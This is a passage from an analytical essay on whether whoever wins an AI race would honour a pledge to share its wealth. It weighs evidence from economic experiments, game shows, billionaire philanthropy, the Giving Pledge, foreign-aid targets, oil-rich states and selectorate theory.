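The behaviour of the favoured players is more informative about a winner. They destroyed money too, but many probably did it because they expected an attack. One who did so explained afterwards, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players". Only about 15% of the favoured players who destroyed anything treated the poorer players at least as harshly as they treated the other favoured player. Even they may have been retaliating in advance, which a winner nobody can harm has no need to do.

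*Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) reports a related set of experiments. One version carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, which removed the reason for pre-emptive attacks. Zizzo and Oswald describe its results as broadly consistent with theirs, so fear of attack can't explain all the destruction. Across the three experiments, about 80% of those who destroyed or redistributed money took at least as much from richer players as from poorer ones.

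These experiments probably exaggerate everyday spite. The players had come to the laboratory to play a game, and in its final stage they could only destroy money or leave it alone. The experimenters encouraged them to practise on the screen for at least ten minutes, though they never told anyone to destroy anything.

On the other hand, the players had to pay for their spite, while an AI winner could keep other people poor and save money by not paying them. A much weaker wish to stay far ahead might therefore be enough to make it refuse. The experiment is only modest evidence that people at the top have this wish, but it does show that some people will give up money for relative standing, which economists often assume they won't do.

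### Voters in a winning country

When a state wins the race, its citizens may have opinions about sharing with foreigners. The closest evidence on such opinions comes from trade. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) asked 2,350 Americans about a trade policy and randomly varied its effects. Some read that America would gain jobs while its trading partner lost them, others read the reverse, and others read that both countries would gain. Mutz and Kim also varied the number of jobs.

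Americans strongly favoured their own country. Only 22% supported a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 abroad. But on average they didn't want the other country to lose. On a four-point scale, support was 2.78 when America gained and the other country lost, and 2.74 when both gained, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People who scored above the median on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone likes some groups to rank above others, did prefer the policy that hurt the foreigners. So did the half of Americans who had said earlier that trade helps one country's employment by hurting the other's. People with low social dominance scores preferred both countries to gain. The average may also hide mixed feelings, since the same person might like America to pull ahead but feel bad about foreigners losing their jobs.

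For a benefit-sharing pledge, these results suggest that most voters would tolerate foreigners getting richer but would object to paying for it. The 1,000-to-1 result is a problem for the abundance argument, because most people said no even though America would have lost very little. However, one identifiable American would have lost a job, whereas a country that had become a thousand times richer could share without its citizens noticing any loss.

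Several respondents said in their comments that America should look after its own people first and help others afterwards. One mentioned homelessness and queues at the unemployment office as problems to solve first. Great wealth could meet that condition, and respondents who meant what they wrote would then support sharing, though some might keep finding new needs at home.

Voters would also have to believe that sharing hurt nobody at home. Half of the sample thought trade helped employment in other countries and hurt it in America, and only 11% thought it helped both. A politician who wanted to stop the payments could appeal to that suspicion however little they cost. He could say that foreigners were taking advantage of Americans even if America owned the whole thousandfold economy and output was about $370 million a year per citizen, some 3,700 times the guaranteed income.

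All of this pressure depends on the government still listening to voters. This account also leaves out national security, where voters might have better reasons to fear a richer rival than they have in trade.

### Enormous fortunes and comfortable neighbours

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler answers the worry about status by arguing that everyone can have a high standard of living even if wealth is very unequal. A founder who has 1,000 times as much as his neighbour would still have 1,000 times as much if both became 1,000 times richer. Drexler says only that growth can reduce the problem "to some degree".

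He is right that one person can be first without anyone else being poor. But as with his argument about greed, the result depends on when the winner makes the comparison. Before the expansion, the founder can look forward to huge gains with no loss of standing. Once he owns everything, making his neighbours a thousand times richer means giving up a much larger lead, a loss of 6.9*b* by the formula.

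The formula becomes hard to believe at this scale, though. If one person received the whole output of the thousandfold economy, he would have about 126 trillion times the income of somebody living on $1,000 a year. Paying the guaranteed income would reduce that to about 1.3 trillion times. The formula treats this loss as equal to falling from 100 times other people's income to the same income as theirs, and hardly anyone would feel it that way. Above some point, a larger ratio probably adds nothing that a person can see or enjoy. If so, the status cost of paying shrinks almost to zero, and Drexler's reply succeeds for money. (It does not help with a winner who wants power over others.)

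Generosity can also bring status. At a potlatch, a ceremonial feast among Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest, a chief could confirm or raise his rank by giving away large amounts of property. A winner who wanted to be the most admired person in history might decide that the best use of his money was to pay everyone an income. Vanity would give him a reason to pay if he valued the admiration at more than 4.6*b*.

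The desire for admiration may not be enough to make a winner keep his promise. We usually admire people more for giving than for paying what they owe, so he may choose to give something spectacular instead of what he promised. Gifts also impress us partly because of the sacrifice behind them, so if everyone knows that the guaranteed income costs the winner almost nothing, paying it is weak evidence of his generosity. A sole winner may also have nobody left to impress, whereas the chief at the potlatch was competing with other chiefs whose opinions mattered to him.

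### People without equals

No experimenter has studied a person as far ahead of everyone else as an AI winner would be. The richest player in Kuziemko and colleagues' giving experiment had $6 when the next had $5, and the higher-status person in the German question had one and a half times other people's income. We can learn from students at Warwick that envy is common and sometimes strong enough to spend money on, but not how someone would feel about a lead of a trillion to one.

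Surveys of ordinary people are a better guide to some winners than to others. The citizens of a winning state would be much like the Americans in Mutz and Kim's sample. A founder who had beaten every rival might be very different, since people who care a lot about being first are probably more likely to enter such a race and stay in it. If founders score high on social dominance, the average respondent's indifference to foreigners' gains is a poor guide to how founders would feel about other people's gains.

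Winning could also change whom a founder compares himself with. While he has rivals, he may watch their fortunes and resent any pledge that slows him down. After he has beaten them all, he might compare himself with Alexander the Great, or compare his wealth with what it was a year earlier. Paying everyone else $100,000 a year would barely affect either comparison.

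## Experiments on giving and promise-keeping as the stakes rise

The players at Warwick could only destroy one another's money or leave it alone, but in the dictator game people can give money away. An experimenter hands one player, the dictator, a sum, say $10, and lets that player decide how much to pass to a second player, usually a stranger, who has to accept whatever comes, even nothing. The dictator's position is the closest that laboratories have come to that of a winner nobody can punish. A dictator who cared only about money would keep it all.

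Most people give something in the dictator game. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis pooled the results of more than a hundred dictator game experiments. Dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average and gave nothing 36% of the time, according to *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019). In the related ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Offers there average 40–50% in industrialised societies. People who can't reject a low offer are therefore still offered more than half as much, on average, as people who can.

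The average may be the wrong figure for an AI winner, because there would be only one. More than a third of the time, dictators gave nothing, but they may still have had some altruism, unlike the winner with exactly zero altruism that Bostrom and colleagues worried about. If the two players are equally well off, a dollar is worth the same to both, so by the earlier formula a dictator should give only if *w* is above 1, meaning that he cares more about a stranger than about himself. A student with a *w* of 1/100 would keep the $10, but he would pay everyone the guaranteed income if he owned the thousandfold economy.

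In other ways the game probably makes people look too generous. Dictators are usually given their money, while a founder probably thinks he earned his. People give less when they have earned the money, so Larney and colleagues left experiments with earned money out of their analysis. In an experiment by Todd Cherry and two colleagues, most dictators who had earned their money by answering test questions gave nothing. When the experimenters also couldn't tell who had given what, about 95% gave nothing.

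An AI winner could also take what other people already have. Engel found that letting dictators take money made no significant difference to giving, but FORRT's *Dictator games* entry records a reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann that found a substantial effect. In the experiments that introduced this option, far fewer people gave anything when they could also take. Perhaps people felt that leaving the other player's money alone was generous enough, and a winner with a decisive advantage could easily feel the same.

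### What happens to the share as the sum grows

Larney and colleagues collected experiments that changed the sum of real money while keeping the rest of the game the same. They found 18 such comparisons for the dictator game and 13 for the ultimatum game, with 3,233 participants in all. Dictators gave away a slightly smaller share of larger sums, a difference of 0.145 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). If the standard deviation of gifts is about 25 percentage points, which is a rough guess, the share fell by a little under four points. In the ultimatum game, the difference was practically zero, at 0.017 standard deviations.

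In half of the dictator experiments, even the higher stake was at most $20, and the typical experiment raised the sum by a factor of only 4.5. Experiments that raised it by more tended to find a larger fall in the share given. Larney and colleagues fitted a line to this pattern, which puts the fall at 0.243 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the sum, minus a constant 0.048. The table applies their line to Engel's average, treating it as the share people give away out of $10.

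| Sum to divide | Share given if the gift stayed at $2.83 | Share given if the percentage stayed the same | Share given on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| $100 | 2.8% | 28.3% | 23% |
| $1,000 | 0.28% | 28.3% | 17% |
| $10,000 | 0.03% | 28.3% | 11% |

What people give is much closer to a fixed percentage of their money than to a fixed amount, though the percentage shrinks as the sum grows. On the fitted line, a dictator with a thousand times as much money gives away about 400 times as much. This is discouraging for a proportional pledge, since people seem to become a little less willing to give up a given percentage as the sum grows. It is encouraging for a fixed pledge, because the dollar amount they give keeps rising while the amount they promised stays the same.

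Nobody knows how far this decline continues. The whole output of the thousandfold economy is about sixteen tenfold steps above $10. If the share fell by a sixth of its value at each step, as it roughly does between the first two rows, the winner would still give away about 1.5%, more than twice the 0.63% needed for the guaranteed income. If it kept falling by about six percentage points at each step, as the fitted line implies, it would reach zero before the fifth step. We can't tell from the data which pattern would hold, because none of the dictator experiments raised the sum more than a hundredfold.

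Even the evidence from raising the stakes a hundredfold is weak. It comes from Bangladesh, where Leibbrandt and colleagues let people divide either about one day's wages or about a hundred days' wages. When they described the choice as giving, the larger sum reduced generosity by 1.1 standard deviations, by far the largest fall in the collection. When they described it as taking from the other player, the larger sum made no clear difference. Only about 20 people faced the high stakes in each version, so chance may explain much of the difference between the two results.

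### Rich people and small sums

When the sum being shared is larger, giving away each percentage point of it costs more. Under a fixed pledge, the amount owed stays the same while the giver's wealth grows, so the closest tests are experiments in which rich people decide about small amounts.

In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy studied Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank. Each received €100 to divide with somebody on a low income, who had to accept the result. The millionaires gave away about €71 on average, two and a half times the share Engel found, and nearly half of them gave everything. They offered slightly less when the other player could reject the offer, so having full control over the split didn't make them less generous.

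This is roughly what we would expect from slight kindness. On the logarithmic assumption, €100 matters 50 times as much to somebody with €20,000 as to somebody with €1 million, so any millionaire with a *w* above 1/50 should give away the full amount. Yet more than half kept some of it, which is odd because the extra euros can't have made any difference to their lives. Maybe they were following a rule about fair division, such as an even split, and hardly thought about who needed the money. Someone who follows such a rule may be generous with a small windfall but not with his fortune.

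The millionaires also knew that researchers would see what they gave. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided this by studying people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They put somebody else's letter through the doors of 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor households, with average wealth of about €27,000, in a Dutch city. The semi-transparent envelope showed a card from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. The gift was €5 or €20. To return the letter, people only had to drop it into a public mailbox.

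| Contents of the envelope | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| Bank-transfer card | 85.6% | 47.8% |
| Both kinds together | 81% | 38% |

The rich were also far more likely to return a card that only the grandson could use, so their not needing the money doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Poverty seems to have made even a small errand harder. Among poor households, the chance of returning an envelope fell by about eight percentage points with each week since payday, while rich households showed no such trend.

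An earlier version of the study, *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (2017), used a model that allowed for financial pressure and for the greater value of a euro to the poor. From this model, the same three economists concluded that the two groups were equally well-meaning. In the terms used above, *w* was the same and only *c* differed. If they were right, the result supports the abundance argument, because money made people behave better without making them kinder. The 2021 version is more cautious. After statistical controls, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely than poor ones to return a transfer card, and Andreoni and colleagues say they can't identify the reason from their data.

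Almost a quarter of the rich households failed to return cash, even though €20 is less than a thousandth of one per cent of their average wealth. Greed probably explains little of this, because 14.4% of them also failed to return the transfer cards, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Some people must have forgotten or not bothered. The grandson lost his present whatever the reason, and a guaranteed income could also fail to arrive through neglect if it depended on somebody in a winning company getting round to sending it.

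Wealth may make this kind of neglect worse. According to PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money*, a study in *Scientific Reports* found that people of higher status were more generous with money but less generous with time. A promise that needs only a bank transfer would suit them better than one that needs continuing attention.

### Promises made in private

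None of these people had promised anything. In *Promises and Partnership*, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) tested how a promise affects what people do. In their game, player A can end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate, which gives B $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12.

B is in a position much like the winner's, because A has to trust B first and can do nothing afterwards. A can also never be sure that B cheated, because A gets nothing one time in six even when B cooperates. Without communication, 44% of the Bs cooperated. When they could first send A a written message, which many used to promise to cooperate, 67% did. Each version had only about 40 pairs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but fear of exposure can hardly explain it.

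Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt. B's promise raises A's hopes, and B doesn't want to disappoint A. Christoph Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated this explanation from the simpler one that people dislike breaking their word. He let pairs of players talk before either knew which of them would have the power to decide, so they made their promises under the same uncertainty as companies and states that are still racing to build AI. Then he gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could see what someone else had told the new partner, but the new partner didn't know about the switch and so expected just as much as before.

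In Vanberg's experiment, about 73% of deciders cooperated when they had made the promise themselves. When somebody else had made it, about 54% did, roughly the same as when nobody had promised the recipient anything. A broken promise would have disappointed the recipient equally whoever had made it, so people seem to mind breaking their own word in particular. A founder who makes a pledge and then wins is like the first group, but a new chief executive or newly elected government that inherits the pledge is like the second, and may share no more than they would have without it.

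In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, cooperating cost B $4. For somebody with an income of $50,000, losing $4 lowers the logarithm of income by 0.00008. That is about an eightieth of the winner's loss from paying the guaranteed income in the thousandfold economy, but more than ten times its loss in the millionfold economy. So if this dislike of breaking one's word can outweigh $4, it is clearly strong enough to make the winner pay in the millionfold economy, but it may not be in the thousandfold one. Some players would surely have given up much more to keep their word, but they never had to in this game.

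### Split or steal

Contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls* played for far higher stakes. At the end of each episode, two of them secretly chose whether to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. They could talk first and make promises, but these weren't binding. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analysed the choices of 574 contestants in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416, the median was £4,300 and the largest was £100,150.

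Overall, 53% of contestants chose to split. The share was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45% as jackpots grew, but van den Assem and colleagues found no further decline above roughly £1,500. Someone who splits with another splitter gives up half of the jackpot whatever its size, so contestants, like dictators in the dictator game, seem to think in percentages.

The high figure for small jackpots is more encouraging for the abundance argument. Several hundred pounds would be an enormous sum in a laboratory, but contestants apparently regarded it as "peanuts" on a show where others played for tens of thousands. In the early episodes, before people had seen the show and learned what to expect, doubling the largest jackpot contestants could have reached made them more than 12 percentage points more likely to split the actual one. People judge what they give up partly by comparing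 it with the other sums in view. A winner who compared the guaranteed income with its own fortune would be giving up 0.63%, which ought to seem small for as long as the winner stayed that rich. A promised tenth of the fortune would never seem small, however rich the winner became. Even with small jackpots, though, more than a quarter of the contestants stole.

About half of the contestants explicitly promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to do it than the rest. Van den Assem and colleagues found no better predictor of a contestant's choice. They don't conclude that promising caused people to split, since those who had already decided to split had no reason to avoid saying so. An earlier study of a similar Dutch show, by Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, found that promises were associated with cooperation when contestants volunteered them, but not when the host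 prompted them. If company pledges work the same way, a pledge that a founder makes under questioning by legislators is weaker evidence than one he offers unprompted.

*Malleable Lies* (2019) reports that contestants were less likely to cooperate if their statements were conditional or only implied what they would do. The idea is that people who mean to steal still dislike lying, so they look for words they can later defend as true. For example, "I came here to split" describes a past intention without promising anything. Similarly, a founder who pledges to share when the time is right can decline to share and still say he never lied.

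Contestants also held grudges. Those whose final opponent had earlier tried to vote them off the show were about 21 percentage points less likely to split, though this comes from only 28 people. The people an AI winner promised to share with might also include the rivals who had tried hardest to stop it.

### Cameras, neighbours and very large sums

The show doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a promise from the effect of being watched. Millions of people saw every choice, and a contestant who expected the other to steal could split without losing any money and look nice on television. Everybody was on camera, so the cameras alone can't explain why promisers split more often than the rest. But they may have made it more embarrassing to steal after promising than to steal without having promised. The private experiments of Charness and Dufwenberg and of Vanberg are better evidence of what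 a promise does without an audience. In both, a person's own promise seems to have added around 20 percentage points.

All of these stakes are tiny in money terms compared with a winner's. The guaranteed income would cost $800 trillion a year, more than four billion times the largest *Golden Balls* jackpot. The gap is much narrower relative to what people have. A contestant on the median British wage of the time, about £20,600 a year, who shared a median jackpot with another splitter gave up £2,150. That lowers the logarithm of that year's income by 0.09. The winner's loss on the same measure from paying the guaranteed income in the thousandfold economy would be about a fourteenth of that, and its loss from giving away a tenth would be slightly more than the contestant's. Many ordinary people gave up that much, but they did it once and with an audience, whereas the winner would have to pay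 every year.

It is harder to correct for the fact that the participants all still had to answer to friends, employers and courts afterwards. Even the trainee accountant who took the whole £100,150 from a man who had chosen to split presumably had to go back to an office where people had watched her do it. The students who kept private promises had learned to do so in a world where people who break their word usually suffer for it, and an hour in a laboratory is too short to unlearn that. A winner with a decisive advantage could go decades without meeting anyone able to object.

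## Observation: what the very rich and rich states have given

Billionaires make decisions about far larger sums than any laboratory experiment could offer, and *Forbes* tracks how much they give away. By 2023 the 400 richest Americans had given more than $250 billion over their lifetimes, less than 6% of their combined net worth. On the 2025 list the total was $319 billion, according to Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*, a reprint of the *Forbes* article. But their wealth had grown faster, to $6.6 trillion, and the share they had given had fallen from 5% to 4.6% in a year.

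In that year the group became $1.2 trillion richer and its recorded giving rose by $32 billion, or about $1 for every $38 gained. The people on the 2026 list are worth $8 trillion, according to CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026). To keep the share they had given at 4.6%, the 400 would have had to give about $67 billion in twelve months, twice as much as the year before.

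These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. *Forbes* divides a person's lifetime gifts by those gifts plus current net worth, and leaves out money still held in a foundation. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, received shares worth about $36 billion in their 2019 divorce. She has given away more than $26 billion and still has about $35 billion, because her remaining shares rose almost as fast as she could give (Lake, 2026, *The MacKenzie Scott paradox*). Her giving comes to 43% by the *Forbes* method, 74% of what she has left, and 72% of what she started with. The *Forbes* method also slightly disadvantages people who gave early, since it counts a donated share at its price on the day of the gift and a retained share at its price now.

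The 400 gave about 0.5% of their wealth in a year, which is roughly 7% of their income if wealth earns 7% a year. A guaranteed income of $100,000 a year for everyone would take only 0.63% of the winner's income in the thousandfold economy. A winner as generous as the 400 would therefore give away more than ten times the cost of that fixed pledge, and could keep it if he chose to spend the money on it rather than on other causes, such as a university.

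But a single winner would probably be much less generous than the group as a whole, as most people on the list are. Buffett alone accounts for a fifth of the $319 billion. Some 40% of the 400 have given less than 1%, 74% have given less than 5%, and only eleven have given 20% or more. In 2020, 247 of the 400 (62%) had given less than 5%, according to the scores in Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes' Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving*. Part of the rise since then comes from better information, since among the people *Forbes* could score, the share who had given less than 5% rose only from about 74% to about 80%.

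The richest of the rich don't give the largest shares of their wealth either. Of the 25 biggest American donors, 17 have given more than 10% of their wealth, but only one of the 12 richest Americans has, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*.

### The Giving Pledge

Most of these people never promised anybody anything. The signers of the Giving Pledge did. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, and its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, either while they are alive or in their wills. It is a proportional pledge that nobody can enforce. (The later 80% pledge by Anthropic's founders is no more binding, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.)

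The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a 2025 review by a progressive think tank, tried to work out who had kept the promise. It counts couples and families as one signer. Of the 57 American signers of 2010, 43 were still alive, and only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. They had donated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. Among all 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half and 13 had given less, though some estates were still unsettled. (The Institute's figures leave one unaccounted for.)

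Of the 2010 signers, 32 were still billionaires, and 29 of those were richer than when they signed, so their fortunes had grown by more than they gave. Together they were worth 283% more, or 166% more after inflation. Their wealth grew by more than 9% a year even after their giving, and they would have had to give away that much more each year to keep it from growing. But American shares more than quintupled over the same period, so someone who put a fortune into an index fund in 2010 and gave nothing away would have gained more than the signers. Their giving may well have slowed the growth of their fortunes.

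The Giving Pledge organisation told Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge*, that the review relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The data are certainly incomplete, but the second complaint doesn't fit the published method, which includes an estimated $164 billion that the original signers gave to foundations, 80% of their total giving. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), a spokeswoman said the pledge had created new norms of generosity and mobilised billions. Chuck Collins, one of the review's writers, blames the way the economy works for the signers getting richer, not the signers themselves.

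A better defence is that the promise isn't due yet. Signers may leave the money in their wills, so a living signer who has given 5% hasn't broken the promise. The headline on Lutz's article says only 9 of 256 signers followed through, but most of the other 247 still have time. The fairest test is whether the 22 signers who have died kept the promise, and eight did.

That result should worry anyone who relies on the abundance argument. A bequest does not reduce the giver's comfort, yet more than half of these signers still fell short, presumably because they preferred to leave the money to their families. An AI winner might have heirs too, and might also have medicine good enough to postpone his death indefinitely, in which case a promise to give at death would never fall due.

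Money in a foundation has left the donor's fortune but may not have reached anybody else. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) found that the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion paid out a median of 5.1% in 2024, a year when foundations' investments returned an estimated 12%. The law seems to make them pay out 5% but hardly any more, and some pay out less in a given year. The Lilly Endowment, now the largest American foundation, more than doubled its assets after 2022 because of the boom in weight-loss drugs, but paid out only 3% in 2024. It reached 5% in 2025 for the first time since 2009.

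Enforcement may not be the whole explanation, though. Donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later gifts, have no legal minimum payout. But the four big sponsors of such funds that Collins and colleagues examined granted $1 for every $6.84 they held in 2025, or about 15%. The foundations of the original Giving Pledge signers paid out a median of 9.2% in 2023, well above the legal minimum for foundations.

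### Buffett's 99% and Bezos's $10 billion

Buffett promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth. When he died on 1 December 2026, he had given at least $66 billion and still had about $157.5 billion (Hanson 2026, *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*). By the *Forbes* method, he had therefore given about 30%. The rest of his shares are due to go to four family foundations by the end of 2034. If they do, he will have kept one of the largest pledges anyone has made as a share of their wealth.

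His reason for making it resembles the utility with a ceiling described earlier. He wrote in 2010 that spending more than a small part of his fortune on himself and his children would make none of them happier. Fowler (2026), in *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*, quotes him telling a reporter, "I've never given up a meal, a movie, a vacation trip". Fowler means this as a criticism, but it supports the abundance argument as an example of a very rich man giving away tens of billions because he wouldn't miss them.

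Fowler also complains about control. Buffett's three children will decide what happens to the money, and the 2034 deadline covers only the transfer of the shares to the foundations. In 2010 Buffett had wanted the proceeds spent within ten years of settling his estate. Most of his promise now also depends on trustees whom a court can hold to their duties, while an AI winner's heirs might not answer to any such court.

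In 2020 Bezos pledged a fixed $10 billion to fight climate change, all of it by 2030. That was nearly 8% of his fortune of about $130 billion, but it is less than 3% of the roughly $377 billion he has now. By the autumn of 2026 his fund had granted about $2.4 billion, according to John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*. To finish on time it would have to grant nearly $2 billion a year, about five times its average so far. Its grants have been getting bigger, and he may still meet the deadline. But he fell behind even as his fortune nearly tripled. He hasn't refused to pay, and the money he still owes is 2% of what he has, so the delay looks less like greed than like the neglect that left the Dutch grandfather's grandson without his present.

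### Half a century of the 0.7% target

Rich states made their best-known promise to share in October 1970. The United Nations General Assembly asked each economically advanced country to make its "best efforts" to give at least 0.7% of its national product in official aid by the middle of the decade. This too is a proportional pledge that no one enforces, and its wording is weak. The United States never accepted the target.

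Income per person in rich countries has more than doubled since then, after inflation. In 1970 the members of the Development Assistance Committee, the OECD's club of donors, gave about a third of 1% of their national income. The share fell to about 0.22% around the turn of the century and rose to 0.37% by 2023. In 2024, by the OECD's preliminary count, they gave $212 billion, or 0.33%. Aid grew several-fold in real terms, but only because incomes did, which is roughly what the logarithmic assumption predicts for a proportional pledge.

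The guaranteed income's 0.63% is only slightly less than the 0.7% aid target that most rich countries have missed for half a century. Anyone who expects a winner to give 0.63% because it is so little has to explain why France and Japan have fallen short of 0.7%. But the aid record also gives the abundance argument some support. Rich countries gave 0.33% without anyone forcing them, and the same share of the thousandfold economy would pay everyone alive about $52,000 a year. About an eighth of the 2024 aid was spent on housing refugees in the donor countries, but excluding that share would still leave about $45,000 per person.

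Economic growth didn't protect rich states' aid budgets from other demands. Aid fell by 7% in real terms in 2024, and in June 2025 the OECD projected a further fall of 9–17% for that year, after the United States, Germany, Britain and France had all announced cuts. The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID. When the health-research organisation KFF asked Americans in early 2025 how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid, the average answer was about 26%, but the true figure was about 1%. At least where voters have a say, a low cost helps protect a promise only if they know the cost is low.

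Four countries met the target in 2024: Norway (1.02%), Luxembourg (1.00%), Sweden (0.79%) and Denmark (0.71%). Switzerland, Ireland and the United States are also rich but give much smaller shares. In *From Domestic to International Justice* (1995), Alain Noël and Jean-Philippe Thérien found that countries with social-democratic welfare institutions gave more aid. People used to sharing with strangers at home may find it natural to share with strangers abroad. In the three Scandinavian countries, parties on the left and right also agreed on the target for decades, so no government could win many votes by abandoning it.

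The promise has weakened even in Sweden and Norway. Sweden used to aim to give 1% of national income in aid. In 2022 a new government replaced that target with a fixed sum of 56 billion kronor a year, and later lowered it to 53 billion. The ministers surely knew that a fixed sum would shrink as a share of income as the economy grew. Norway had one of the richest years any country has had in 2022, when its income from gas soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its aid rose in kroner but fell from 0.93% to 0.86% of national income, below its 1% goal. Aid went back above 1% in 2023, largely because of help to Ukraine.

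Britain's aid reached 0.7% of national income in 2013, and in 2015 Parliament made that target a legal duty. But under the Act, a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament, and the courts have no role. Britain can also repeal the law it wrote, so the law is a poor substitute for an outside enforcer. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, citing the pandemic, and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence.

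### Three places that found oil

In one way, sudden resource wealth resembles winning the AI race more closely than foreign aid does, because a government gains a fortune without needing much of its people's labour and then decides how much to share with them.

| | Output per person | What reached the public |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About $87,000 (2024) | A state fund worth about $350,000 per person, which pays for a fifth to a quarter of public spending |
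| Alaska | About $95,000 (2024) | A dividend of $1,000 each in 2025 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Over $20,000 at its peak, around 2010 | 2–3% of the budget for health and education in 2008 and 2011 |

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Since 2001 governments have followed a rule to spend only the fund's expected real return, at first 4% of its value a year and now 3%. The rule is a proportional pledge, mostly to future Norwegians. No court enforces it, and governments may depart from it in a bad year, but they have largely kept it because every government faces voters and an opposition that can read the fund's accounts.

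Alaska's promise was more explicit. Its Permanent Fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident since 1982, under a formula that shares out about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. The formula held for more than thirty years. Then the oil price fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, which cut each person's dividend to $1,022. A state senator sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like any other spending, and legislators have set the amount themselves ever since. In 2025 they paid $1,000, when the formula would have paid well over $3,000.

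The fund had grown from about $53 billion in 2015 to over $80 billion, but the state's other income had shrunk, and Alaska has no income tax to replace it. Legislators could have introduced one, but they found it easier to cut the dividend, even though the residents who received it were also their voters. So the promise failed when the government felt short of money, despite the fund's growth.

Oil production took off in the 1990s in Equatorial Guinea, a small country on the coast of Central Africa ruled by President Teodoro Obiang since a coup in 1979. Output per person rose from a few hundred dollars to more than $20,000, but a 2006 household survey found that about 77% of people were poor. In *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017), Human Rights Watch reported that the government spent around 80% of its budget on large construction projects, some of doubtful use, and only 2–3% on health and education.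 The president's son bought a mansion in Malibu and a collection of Michael Jackson memorabilia. Only foreign authorities could make him give anything back. The United States Justice Department made him surrender $30 million in assets in 2014, and a French court convicted him of embezzlement in 2017.

Equatorial Guinea shows that a ruler can become enormously richer while his people stay poor, even when basic health care for them would have cost him very little. It isn't evidence about whether rulers keep promises, because nobody there had a pledge to enforce.

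### Why some rulers share with so few

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on whether rulers are kind. To stay in power, every ruler needs the support of a certain number of people, called the "winning coalition". This may be half of the voters in a democracy, or a few generals and officials in a dictatorship. Its members come from the "selectorate", the larger pool of people who could belong to the coalition. Rulers can spend on public goods such as clinics, which help everybody, or on private rewards for the coalition alone.

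Suppose a ruler governs 1,000 people, and each unit he spends on clinics is worth 0.01 to every person. If he needs ten supporters, a unit divided among them gives each 0.1, ten times what they would get from the clinics. If he needs 500, a unit divided among them gives each only 0.002, so clinics benefit them more. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when he needs 100.

The ruler who needs ten supporters can also keep more for himself. Anyone in the population could replace one of the ten, so a supporter who helps a rival to power has only about a 1% chance of a place in the rival's coalition. Even if the rival would divide all 1,000 units among ten people, giving each 100, the supporter can expect only 1 unit by switching sides. The ruler can therefore keep his coalition loyal with just over 10 units and do as he likes with the remaining 990 or so. A ruler who needs 500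 supporters must spend more to keep them loyal, because they would benefit from a rival's clinics whether or not the rival included them in his coalition.

If everything were multiplied by a thousand, the ruler with ten supporters would keep 990,000 units. The added wealth would give him no new political reason to build clinics, so the abundance argument depends entirely on what he does with the part he can spend as he pleases. An AI winner whose machines do the work of soldiers and officials might need even fewer supporters than ten.

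The book's most striking example is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and also personally owned the Congo. In Belgium, where he needed broad support, his reign brought better schools and laws to protect workers. In the Congo, where he needed hardly anybody's, his agents killed and mutilated people for rubber. As it is the same man in both places, a difference in character can't explain it. (Racism might explain a good deal of it.)

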